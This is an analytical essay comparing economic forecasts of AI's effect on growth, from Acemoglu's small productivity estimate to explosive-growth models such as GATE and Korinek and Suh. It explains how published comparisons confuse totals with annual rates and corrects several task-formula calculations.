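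AI can also speed up its own progress by improving chip designs and helping to build more chip factories. Forethought, a research group, put the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The chip production loop is probably the slowest to start because the factories have to be built first.

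*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback loops in one model. Research or automation in one sector can make research in another more productive. For example, faster chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition as a return on spending, in which each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

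In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5 percent of other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This assumes much less than machines that do all work, and the result comes close to contradicting Trammell and Korinek's doubts about automating research alone. It also depends heavily on how strongly progress in software helps everything else. Bottlenecks don't prevent the result in their model, provided automation of tasks advances quickly enough.

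Much of this has not yet been measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several problems for future work, including estimating empirically the condition for acceleration when the economic loop is present. Economists have mostly measured the returns to research in periods of steady growth, and the returns could be quite different if research effort suddenly multiplied. Another problem is research taste, the ability to choose promising questions. If AI has poor taste, a million extra AI researchers could spend most of their time on dead ends.

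### How likely the forecasters think it is

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 would require AI that greatly speeds up the automation of a very wide range of tasks, in research and in the use of new technology as well as in ordinary production. The estimates he had of whether such AI would arrive in time varied widely. AI practitioners in one survey put the chance of full automation by 2080 at about 30 or 60 percent, depending on how the question was worded. For human-level AI by the same year, Cotra's draft forecast gave about 70 percent and Davidson's earlier study of historical analogies gave 15 percent. His own figure of more than 30 percent falls within this range.

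In 2021 Davidson also thought that trends in the economic data made explosive growth unlikely within 20 years. Every expert in a survey he consulted was 90 percent sure that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100. He gives this limited weight because the experts were not prompted to think about advanced AI or asked about outcomes they considered unlikely.

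Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can do most or all economic tasks. If such AI arrives, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50 percent, and they call any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. Early in the paper, they make a much stronger claim, giving about even odds to widespread automation and explosive growth both happening. The two estimates are consistent only if they are almost certain that such AI will arrive. They argue for the conditional estimate and explain in a footnote that they do not argue for the unconditional one in the paper.

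All these probabilities are the forecasters' judgments after looking at the models. The models give a growth rate for each set of assumptions, but not the probability that the assumptions hold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes both reports as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against high confidence, because the forecasts apply growth models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

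### Inside GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model adds a timetable. Its first module turns investment in chips and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In another module, using more of that compute to train an AI system increases the kinds of task it can handle, and the compute left to run the system determines the number of digital workers. The last module combines the digital workers with people, ordinary capital and natural resources to produce output, some of which pays for more compute.

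In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time. In the default version, the planner knows in advance that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Because world wages total about $50 trillion a year, the planner invests heavily to reach full automation sooner. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best amount to invest in 2025, according to the model, was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. They compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate project.

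Growth in the model's default run reaches 30 percent a year by 2035, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025). It is already 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They therefore tested the model with three extra obstacles: AI developers capture only a fraction of the value of their research, investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will never get past 30 percent of tasks, and people whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

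| Tasks that AI can do | Extra obstacles | World growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | Can exceed 20% |
| 50–70% | None | About 30% |
| 40% | All three | 12% |
| Nearly all | All three | Above 30% |

Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find such fast growth so far from full automation. Their model's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so unautomated tasks hold back the rest. They conclude that these bottlenecks are weaker than skeptics believe.

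But the result for 30 percent does not describe an economy in which AI learns to do 30 percent of tasks and then stops. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for that case. If machines do all but a fraction $f$ of tasks at almost no cost, and the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. With $f$ at 0.7 and GATE's default elasticity, output rises about 2.5 times. That would be a huge gain, but five years of 20 percent growth would use it up. Growth continues in GATE because AI goes on to take over the next 10 percent of tasks and the next, and because the planner has been building chips for years in anticipation. Aghion and Bunel's AI also affects tasks worth 30 percent of GDP, but it stops there and saves only part of the labor cost, so their gain is 6.8 percent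 in a decade.

GATE leaves out robots, since it assumes digital workers can replace people at every task without extra equipment. It also assumes firms adopt AI without the delays Acemoglu emphasizes. Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers nevertheless find the model too conservative, because it leaves out a burst of software progress in which AI improves itself without more chips.

Ege Erdil, whom Cunningham describes as the lead author, says the model gives average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years with some reasonable settings. But his own forecast is slower. In a comment that Cunningham quotes, he wrote that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer". *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives his median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, which excludes work in factories, on building sites and in hospitals.

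Other models of full automation produce much slower growth. Korinek and Suh get about 18 percent a year when machines take over all work within 20 years. RAND finds an average gain of 3.8 percentage points from fully autonomous AI and presents it as an upper bound.

### Physical limits and the speed of construction

Growth of 30 percent a year would eventually run into limits on land and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use, and that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. They estimate that world output could grow about a hundredfold even without any improvement in how efficiently land and energy are used. That would take just under 18 years at 30 percent a year, so these limits allow a period of explosive growth, though perhaps a short one.

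It is harder to say how quickly anyone could build the mines, power stations and factories. China's economy grew by around 10 percent a year for decades, and by about 15 percent in single years, while borrowing existing technology from elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu think that AI could help to double that peak rate to 30 percent. Davidson adds that some businesses already grow by 30 percent a year and that bacteria multiply far faster. Neither comparison is much help, because a growing business can hire from the rest of the economy and bacteria don't face regulatory limits such as planning permission. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth at less than half, but admits that he spent very little time on the issue.

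### Regulation and the demand for human work

Governments could restrict the training of AI systems or require people to supervise them in courts and hospitals. Davidson replies that a single country that allowed explosive growth would be enough, because its economy would soon dominate the world's. Erdil and Besiroglu expect attempts to regulate AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s to the 1840s. That example shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from foreigners, but it has less bearing on whether a country's own doctors, lawyers and voters could keep AI out of their workplaces.

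People may also want other people to do certain jobs. Computers have long played better chess than any human, but audiences still watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this preference covers 5 to 10 percent of current tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7 and unlimited machine output on everything else, output rises a thousandfold or more under the formula above. They also try much less favorable numbers, with a quarter of tasks reserved for people and an elasticity of one-third. Output then rises only eightfold, and growth could average 30 percent a year only if the whole transition took less than eight years.

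They rate regulation as unlikely to block explosive growth and human preferences as very unlikely to. They discuss nine objections in all and rate none as likely to succeed, but the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for any single objection. This is partly why they put the odds of explosive growth at about even.

### Ben Jones's review of Davidson

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30 percent growth very unlikely. He objected first to Davidson's argument that growth might rise tenfold again because it had done so once, from 0.3 to 3 percent. Jones answered that this ratio depends on a poorly known ancient growth rate and could be almost anything if that rate was close to zero. He thought history clearly showed only an increase of about 3 percentage points. Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive to the ancient rate, but replied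 that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to rule out 3 percent growth.

Jones also noted that 25 years of 30 percent growth would make people roughly 700 times richer (he rounded this to 1,000), while Americans today earn about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. Davidson suggested that much of the gain could come from giving everyone the standard of living of today's rich. Average output per person was about $10,000 a year, so raising everyone to $1 million would multiply world output by 100, which 18 years of 30 percent growth would achieve. Jones considered this a different theory. Poor countries fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix these. He did find 30 percent growth more plausible if it lasted only about a decade.

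Most of his doubts were about AI that can do a lot but not everything. In 2018 a farmer with a single combine harvester gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet farming has shrunk from about half of US GDP to a couple of percent. As food became cheap, people spent more on things still hard to produce. He expected whatever AI does well to shrink as a share of the economy in the same way. He thought even full automation might not be enough for explosive growth, because more machines don't always produce more of what people want. For example, a million extra self-driving cars would replace drivers but wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

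Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson calculated that it would quadruple, assuming an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds and no movement of workers between tasks. If Jones used the same formula, his answer implies an elasticity of about 0.37. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy, which includes Davidson's elasticity but not the one implied for Jones. However, that range is for substitution between capital and labor as a whole, and the elasticity between individual tasks could be lower.

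## Where do public comparisons of the two go wrong?

Most readers see the small and large forecasts together, in an article or table compiled from other people's papers. Compilers often leave out the units, dates or assumptions, so the forecasts look like rival answers to the same question.

### A ten-year total and an annual rate

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest essay by Anton Shenk in AI Frontiers, compares Acemoglu's estimate, from a 2024 draft, that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years with a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP grows 18 percent a year. Shenk calls this a 25-fold difference, which is 18 divided by 0.71. But the 0.71 percent is a total for the decade, or about 0.07 percent a year, so the ratio of the annual figures is about 250.

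That ratio still compares AI's contribution to TFP with the growth of all output, including the roughly 2 percent that would have occurred without AI. Using Acemoglu's simplest estimate for GDP, 1.16 percent, changes the ratio again.

| Comparison | Acemoglu | Korinek's scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year TFP gain against annual GDP growth | 0.71% | 18% | 25 |
| Annual TFP gain against annual GDP growth | 0.07% | 18% | 250 |
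| GDP growth that AI adds each year | 0.12 points | 16 points | 140 |
| GDP that AI adds after ten years | 1.16% | 329% | 280 |

The last row assumes that 18 percent growth starts immediately, but in Korinek's scenario it starts later. No single ratio can replace Shenk's, because the two figures describe different periods and different kinds of AI.

Shenk also charts US GDP from 2026 to 2035 under nine published estimates. He explains in a note that he applied every growth rate to US GDP "for comparability", although Epoch AI's is for the world, McKinsey's covers 47 countries, and Korinek's is for advanced economies. The Epoch AI line is therefore a US forecast that Epoch AI never made. At 30 percent a year, US output would grow from about $31 trillion to about $330 trillion in nine years.

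The quadrillion-dollar figure in the title seems to involve another mix-up of this kind. Shenk writes that the gap between the forecasts nears that amount by 2035, but his figure is probably a running total. The gap between 30 percent growth and ordinary growth would be about $290 trillion in 2035 itself, and comes to roughly $980 trillion only if one adds up the gaps for every year since 2026.

### One scenario at 7 percent and at 18 percent

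Korinek's scenario comes from a paper he wrote with Donghyun Suh, and other economists have reported it in incompatible ways. In the first footnote of his paper, Acemoglu writes that Korinek and Suh "predict" baseline GDP growth of 100 percent over the next ten years and also consider an "aggressive" increase of 300 percent. Those increases work out to about 7 and 15 percent a year. Cunningham's November 2025 table of forecasts lists the same paper at 18 percent a year, which would multiply GDP by more than five over a decade.

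Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", output grows about 2 percent a year. In "baseline AGI", machines can do every task within 20 years, and in the "aggressive" scenario, within five. In the fourth, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that machines can't do. The 18 percent is the economy's steady growth rate in the baseline AGI scenario after wages have collapsed. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes the scenario the same way, with full automation followed by a transition to 18 percent growth.

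So GDP could double in the first decade and grow 18 percent a year later on. Korinek and Suh give no ten-year totals in their discussion of the simulations, and Acemoglu may have read his total off their chart of output. His number at least covers the right period. Cunningham's is correct for the years after full automation, but most other rows in his table cover the next ten years, so a reader would assume this one does too. The 18 percent follows from assumptions about how much capital produces, how fast it wears out and how patient savers are, so an economy that reached full automation in 50 years would end up at the same rate.

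Acemoglu's word "predict" is also wrong, because Korinek and Suh say they run the simulations to illustrate their theoretical results. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five years each a probability of more than 10 percent. Someone with those views could still have considered ordinary growth the most likely outcome.

In the same footnote, Acemoglu cites Davidson's report when describing people who believe explosive growth is "impending", but Davidson thought it unlikely within 20 years.

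### A model's default run as a forecast

Cunningham labels his growth column "Annual Excess Growth", meaning growth beyond what would have happened without AI. But for Korinek and Suh he enters total growth, 18 percent. Business-as-usual growth is 2 percent, so the excess is 16 points. He also enters total growth for GATE, Epoch AI's simulation, listing 30 percent although the world economy already grows about 3 percent a year.

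Those slips matter little when the comparison is with a forecast of 0.07 percent. The bigger problem is that GATE's 30 percent comes from running the model with its default settings, while Acemoglu chose his inputs as the best available evidence about the real economy. Cunningham does warn readers about this in his notes on each paper, where he reports that Epoch AI designed GATE for "qualitative insights" and includes Erdil's slower personal forecast. He also says that Korinek and Suh's 18 percent requires full automation. But people tend to copy a table without the notes. Shenk's chart also includes both Epoch AI and Korinek and Suh, and he mentions neither Erdil's doubts nor the need for full automation in his note to the chart.

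Some rows aren't independent of one another either. Cunningham lists a 2024 paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, at 2.5 percent a year. As he explains in his notes, they assumed that AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and then calculated the effect on output, consumption and inflation. They took the assumption from earlier work by Goldman Sachs and by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who have their own rows, so the agreement among the three rows is weaker evidence than it seems.

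Three sources report McKinsey's 2023 work with different figures. Cunningham lists it as 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year. Acemoglu gives up to 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year, which is higher partly because it includes other automation. The White House report discussed next gives 2.4 to 4.1 percent, which is a long-run gain in the level of GDP. All three could be accurate reports of McKinsey's work, but a reader who saw them separately would think they came from three different forecasters.

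### The White House's range of 1 to 45 percent

The White House Council of Economic Advisers made a more serious error in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026. The Council wrote that AI could increase GDP "by 1 percent up to more than 45 percent". The supporting table lists effects on the level of GDP, from Acemoglu's estimate of 0.9 to 1.6 percent after ten years at the top to 45 percent or more at the bottom, from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson.

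Hanson's figure is an annual growth rate for a world where AI can do everything people do. Ten years at that rate would make the economy about 41 times as large. The council noted under the table that Hanson's number is not a level, and said elsewhere in the report that AI of this kind is generally outside the scope of its analysis. It still used Hanson's number for the top of its range.

The highest estimate in the table that really is a level also happens to reach 45 percent. It comes from the BIS paper, for which the council reports a gain of 20 to 45 percent after ten years. The range should therefore have been "1 to 45 percent," without "more than." The council's analysis reappeared in April as a chapter of the annual *Economic Report of the President*, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That version replaced Hanson's number in the table with "See note"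 but kept the sentence with "more than 45 percent."

Yeni Şafak's *AI could boost GDP by up to 45%* (2026), a story from the news agency Anadolu, gives the January range as 1 to 45 percent. Leaving out "more than" accidentally corrected the council's mistake. But the headline doesn't say how long the 45 percent gain would take, and a gain of that size in one year is quite different from the same gain over ten.

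The council also argued that AI-related investment added to GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates", presumably including Acemoglu's. This confuses spending on AI with the benefits of using it. A data center adds to GDP while a company is building it, even if nobody ever uses it. Acemoglu's estimate excludes spending by model developers, and the council notes in a footnote that the 1.3 percent comes before any productivity gains.

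### Headlines from an extreme scenario

In September 2026 a research institute at the AI company Anthropic published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) states that the scenarios "are not predictions" and attaches no probabilities to them. Compared with what it would be without AI, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one.

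Within days, Euronews published *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026), taking its headline only from the extreme scenario.

The 15 percent is the growth rate that the extreme scenario reaches by 2030. *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%* (Ferreira, 2026) also led with the extreme case. Its full headline continues with "up to $44.4 trillion in four years", which is the size of the whole economy in that scenario. Output would be $33.6 trillion without AI, so AI's contribution is about $11 trillion.

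The 15 percent and 32 percent figures describe the same scenario, though readers could not tell this from the headlines. Growth speeds up toward the end, so it averages only about 9 percent a year over the four years.

*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) avoids these problems with only a few more sentences. It gives all three scenarios and the assumption behind each. AI is used for 4 percent of tasks in the modest scenario and 12 percent in the substantial one, and it does nearly a third of the economy's work in the extreme one. The article also lists what the model leaves out, including recessions, political resistance and advances in robotics.

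Korinek and colleagues built their model because published estimates rest on different frameworks and are hard to compare. Yet they describe the modest scenario's 1.6 percent as only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. The two figures are similar, but their modeled economy reaches its figure by 2030, in roughly half the time Acemoglu allows, so AI adds considerably more to growth each year in their scenario.

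They place Korinek and Suh's simulations with the extreme scenario. Korinek therefore helped produce both the 18 percent figure that Shenk set against Acemoglu's and a scenario whose GDP gain is close to Acemoglu's. The gap between the 18 percent figure and Acemoglu's comes from what each scenario assumes about AI, not from the two economists' temperaments.

### When the forecasts are rivals

Potlogea and Ho introduce GATE by contrasting Acemoglu's gain of under 2 percent in ten years with world growth above 30 percent a year, and then ask, "So who's right?" Both sides may be right. Korinek and Suh, for instance, claim that growth reaches 18 percent a year if machines can do all work. Acemoglu expects AI to affect about 5 percent of the US economy within his ten years, so his forecast does not describe that case. US growth figures for 2034 could show that his estimate was wrong, but they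 could show that Korinek and Suh were wrong only if machines were doing all the work by then and growth was still slow.

The forecasts conflict when both are unconditional claims about the same decade. If Acemoglu's estimate is right, an outright prediction that AI will double US GDP by 2034 is wrong, and transformative AI either won't arrive by then or won't spread fast enough to matter. He accepts this implication, at least for science, where he considers large advances from AI unlikely within ten years. Shenk overstates the dispute, however, by describing it as one about whether AI's limitations are "permanent", since Acemoglu's estimate only requires them to last into the mid-2030s.

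Economists at the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's method to Europe and estimated a gain of about 1 percent over five years. According to Cunningham, they chose five years instead of ten because the method doesn't capture transformational effects in the longer run. The assumption that AI won't have such effects is easier to believe over a shorter period.

It also matters whether a low estimate is an average over all possible outcomes or only the most likely one. Take Acemoglu's GDP gain of 1.16 percent, and suppose there is also a small chance that GDP doubles in ten years, which would leave it 64 percent higher than ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. With a 1 percent chance of doubling, the average gain is

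$$0.01 \times 64 + 0.99 \times 1.16 \approx 1.8 \text{ percent}$$

If transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, the average forecast is about 7.5 percent. Acemoglu's 1.16 percent is therefore too low to be an average if that chance is even a few percent, though it could still be the most likely outcome if the chance were much larger. He calls the figure an "upper bound", which, taken literally, would rule out any chance of transformative AI. Since he doesn't completely rule out a rapid revolution, his figure makes most sense as an estimate for the case in which none happens.

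Forecasts that assume similar AI can also be compatible if they cover different periods. Goldman Sachs's forecast of an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year doesn't directly challenge Acemoglu's, because in the passage that Cunningham quotes, it covers the ten years "following widespread business adoption". Goldman Sachs observed that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. If AI followed that pattern, much of the boom would come after the decade that Acemoglu's forecast covers.

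The clearest conflict is between the two estimates in the MIT Stone Center's calculator, Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent. Both are for the same quantity over the same ten years, so they can't both be right.

### What a fair comparison states

A reader needs five facts about each forecast:

- the quantity, including whether the number is a total or an annual rate and whether it counts growth that would have happened without AI
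- the country or group of countries
- the period, or the event that starts the clock
- what AI can do, and how widely people use it
- how likely the forecaster thinks all this is, or that the forecaster gave no probability

Here are three of the forecasts in that form.

| | Acemoglu | Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | GATE, default run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.66% in total | 18% a year | 30% a year |
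| Quantity | TFP that AI adds | Growth of all output | Growth of all output |
| Place | United States | A model economy resembling an advanced country | World |
| Period | Ten years from about 2024 | After full automation, which takes up to 20 years | By 2035 |
| Assumed AI | Affects tasks worth 4.6% of GDP | Does every task people can do | Takes over more tasks each year, eventually all of them |
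| Probability | None given | More than 10%, according to Korinek in 2023 | None given; Erdil expects slower growth |

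## What does the task formula give for much stronger AI?

Acemoglu multiplies the share of GDP that AI affects by the average cost saving on that share. Someone who expects much stronger AI can keep his formula and put in larger numbers.

| What AI does | GDP share affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's baseline | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Pays for itself on every exposed task | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
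| Also removes all labor costs on those tasks | 20% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| Saves 14.4% on every task in the economy | 100% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Removes all labor costs in the economy | 100% | 53.5% | 53.5% |

In the fourth row, roofers and surgeons save as much as the writers and customer service agents in the 2023 experiments. That is a lot to ask of any technology. Acemoglu notes that experts put the saving from industrial robots at about 30 percent of labor costs, close to his 27 percent for AI, and robots affected only some factory work. (The last two rows are slightly low, because labor's share of costs is 57.6 percent in the economy as a whole.)

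The second row is close to what the economist Tyler Cowen expects. In a July 2026 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, Cowen said he would be shocked if AI did less than the IT boom of the late 1990s, which added at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Over ten years, half a point a year would raise output per hour by about 5 percent, which requires a TFP gain of 2.9 percent if capital grows in step with output.

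Acemoglu told Cowen that he would revise his own numbers up "a little bit, but not radically". He thought AI agents might speed up adoption within two or three years by producing applications that small firms could use off the shelf. In his formula, faster adoption would mostly raise the share of exposed tasks on which firms use AI, so his estimate would move toward the second row but not above it.

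### A decade of fast growth, then none

If AI removed all labor costs over ten years, the task formula would give a TFP gain of 53.5 percent, or about 4.4 percent a year. Growth would then return to its old rate, because no labor costs would remain to save. The models of explosive growth assume much the same AI but get growth of 18 or 30 percent a year indefinitely, because their economies keep investing in more machine workers.

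Acemoglu's method allows for some investment. To get from TFP to GDP, he divides by labor's share of income, 0.57, which is reasonable when AI affects 4.6 percent of GDP. But as machines take over all work, labor's share approaches zero, and the calculated GDP gain grows without limit. Acemoglu explains that output could become infinite in his full model, because some output goes into machines that produce more output, so he imposes a condition to prevent this. His framework can therefore give explosive results too, but the short formula for TFP leaves out the step that causes them.

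### Why the formula fails for large changes

A small cost saving is almost the same as a small productivity gain, and Acemoglu writes in a footnote that he treats the two as synonymous. If a task costs 1 percent less, the same budget buys 1.01 percent more of it. But if everything costs 53.5 percent less, the same budget buys 115 percent more, because 1/0.465 is 2.15. The last row of the table therefore shows less than half the gain it should, even if people keep producing the same mix of things.

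In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) consider a person who divides limited time among several tasks, some of which AI speeds up. The speedup on the old mix of tasks gives a lower bound on the gain, since the person can always keep that mix and may find a better one. How long the new mix would have taken without AI gives an upper bound, but it can be far too high.

Cunningham and Whitfill give the example of personal apps, which one of them now builds with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Each app would once have taken him months, and he built almost none, so the apps can't have been worth months of work to him. The two call these "Cadillac tasks" and suspect that they help explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while GDP and TFP grow modestly.

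Cunningham and Whitfill also show what Hulten's theorem assumes when someone applies it to a large change. Their version uses the logarithm of the fall in cost and assumes that people do about 1 percent more of a task whenever its cost falls by 1 percent, so they spend the same amount on it at any price. If the cost falls to zero, the gain is infinite. Acemoglu's version uses the saving itself, so the gain from making a task free is only the task's share of GDP. The two versions agree for tiny changes.

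### The exact gain from free tasks

The right answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Let $p_i$ be the cost of task $i$ relative to its cost before AI, and $s_i$ its original share of all costs. If the elasticity is the same between all tasks, a unit of output costs

$$c = \left(\sum_i s_i\, p_i^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Before AI, every $p_i$ is 1 and the shares add up to 1, so $c$ is 1. Now let tasks with a combined share $s$ become free. Their costs are zero, and as long as $\sigma$ is below one, their terms drop out of the sum and leave $1-s$. Output from the same inputs rises in proportion to $1/c$:

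$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = (1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Erdil and Besiroglu use this formula, with $1-s$ as the fraction of tasks that machines don't do. If tasks must stay in fixed proportions ($\sigma = 0$), output rises by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the value Acemoglu uses for wages and investment, the factor is $1/(1-s)^2$.

For tasks that become cheaper but not free, the gain comes from the cost formula with $p_i = 0.856$, a saving of 14.4 percent. In the last row below, the tasks people do (53.5 percent of costs) become free, and the tasks machines already do stay the same.

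| What AI does | Acemoglu's formula | Exact, $\sigma = 0$ | Exact, $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's baseline | 0.66% | 0.67% | 0.69% |
| Pays for itself on every exposed task | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Also removes all labor costs on those tasks | 10.7% | 12% | 25% |
| Saves 14.4% on every task | 14.4% | 17% | 17% |
| Removes all labor costs | 53.5% | 115% | 362% |

Acemoglu's shortcut is therefore fine for his own estimate, but it gives far too small a gain for AI that does all human work. The exact gain in that case, at $\sigma = 0.5$, is 362 percent, nearly seven times the shortcut's result. Spread over ten years, that is 16.5 percent a year, close to the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's scenario. The resemblance is a coincidence, because their rate continues indefinitely, while this one would fall by about half if the same gain took 20 years.

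The derivation's assumption that input prices stay fixed is also less plausible for the last row. It means that workers displaced from one task are just as useful in another. That is plausible when AI takes over a tenth of all work. If AI takes over everything people do, the only tasks left for them are those that machines do today, such as generating electricity. If people can't do those, output is multiplied by only $(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, which means no gain at $\sigma = 0$ and a gain of 115 percent at $\sigma = 0.5$. A larger gain would then require more machines.

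### Oil shocks and slow sectors

Economists ran into the limits of Hulten's theorem well before generative AI. *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal*, a 2017 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that the price of oil rose rapidly before almost all US recessions, although the oil sector looks too small to cause them.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend the theorem to large changes. In the simplest case, one activity with cost share $s$ becomes more or less productive, and $x$ is the change in the logarithm of its productivity. Then

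$$\Delta \ln Y \approx s\,x - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\sigma)\,s(1-s)\,x^2$$

The first term is the one in Hulten's theorem. If tasks are complements, the second term is negative whether productivity rises or falls, so productivity gains raise output less than the theorem predicts and losses lower it more. For an activity that accounts for a fifth of all costs, Hulten's term alone implies that doubling productivity raises output by 14.9 percent and halving it lowers output by 12.9 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the exact gain is 12.8 percent and the exact loss is 14.7 percent.

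The corrections are larger when the elasticity is lower. Baqaee and Farhi also account for links between industries, returns to scale, and how easily workers and capital can move. Including such effects almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. They also find that nonlinear effects reduced US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. Sectors that improved slowly took up a growing share of sales as other things became cheaper, a pattern called Baumol's cost disease.

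A forecast that multiplied large productivity gains from AI by today's GDP shares would be too high. Acemoglu's version of the formula gives an estimate that is too low because it uses cost savings instead, and these can't exceed 100 percent however productive the machines become. A forecaster could avoid much of either error by updating the shares and costs every year.

### An experiment with 13 models

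*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) applies Acemoglu's formula to steadily improving AI and estimates a productivity gain of 20 percent over ten years. The estimate rests on an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited through the online platform Prolific. Merali screened out about 90 percent of applicants. Some participants worked without AI, and each of the others used one of 13 language models. The tasks included revising a report, evaluating vendor contracts and making slides. Each task paid $15, plus another $15 if experienced professionals rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

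People with AI earned 81.3 percent more base pay per minute, and their grades rose by 0.6 points. Newer models helped more, with each year of progress cutting the time per task by about 8 percent. Merali extends that trend and takes the fifth year as typical of the decade:

$$\frac{1.813}{0.92^5} - 1 \approx 175\%$$

So a worker with AI would be 2.75 times as productive as one without it. The estimate for the whole economy is then

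$$0.199 \times 1.751 \times 0.57 \approx 19.9\%$$

where 0.199 is the share of exposed tasks and 0.57 is labor's share of costs.

This can't be right as a use of Acemoglu's formula. Labor on exposed tasks makes up only 11 percent of costs (19.9 percent times 57 percent), so the formula could not give more than 11 percent even if AI did all that work for free. The trouble is that Merali enters a productivity gain where the formula needs a cost saving. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36 percent of the time, a saving of 64 percent, and the result falls to

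$$0.199 \times 0.637 \times 0.57 \approx 7.2\%$$

The published figure would be exactly right if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 2, meaning that people did much more of any task that became cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exact formula gives 9.7 percent.

Merali also leaves out Acemoglu's estimate that AI will be profitable for only 23 percent of exposed tasks. Restoring that factor lowers the result from 7.2 percent to 1.7 percent. Merali drops it because running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages, and Acemoglu's number comes from computer vision. But without any such factor, 7.2 percent is the gain if every firm uses AI for every exposed task. Merali's estimate is also too low in one respect, because it uses the fifth year, while Acemoglu's formula gives the gain at the end of the decade. Using the tenth year raises the two corrected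 results from 7.2 and 1.7 percent to 8.6 and 2.0 percent.

There are also reasons to doubt the 175 percent. To estimate the yearly trend, Merali sets the model release date to zero for the group without AI, so part of the trend may come from having AI at all, which the 81.3 percent already counts. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average across all participants and about 25 minutes in the group without AI, which is hard to reconcile with such a large gain in speed. A few people who finish very quickly can skew average pay per minute. The gains were also much smaller, and not statistically significant, on "agentic" tasks that required several steps with outside tools. But participants had only a chatbot with limited access to tools, so those results may be a poor guide to today's agents.

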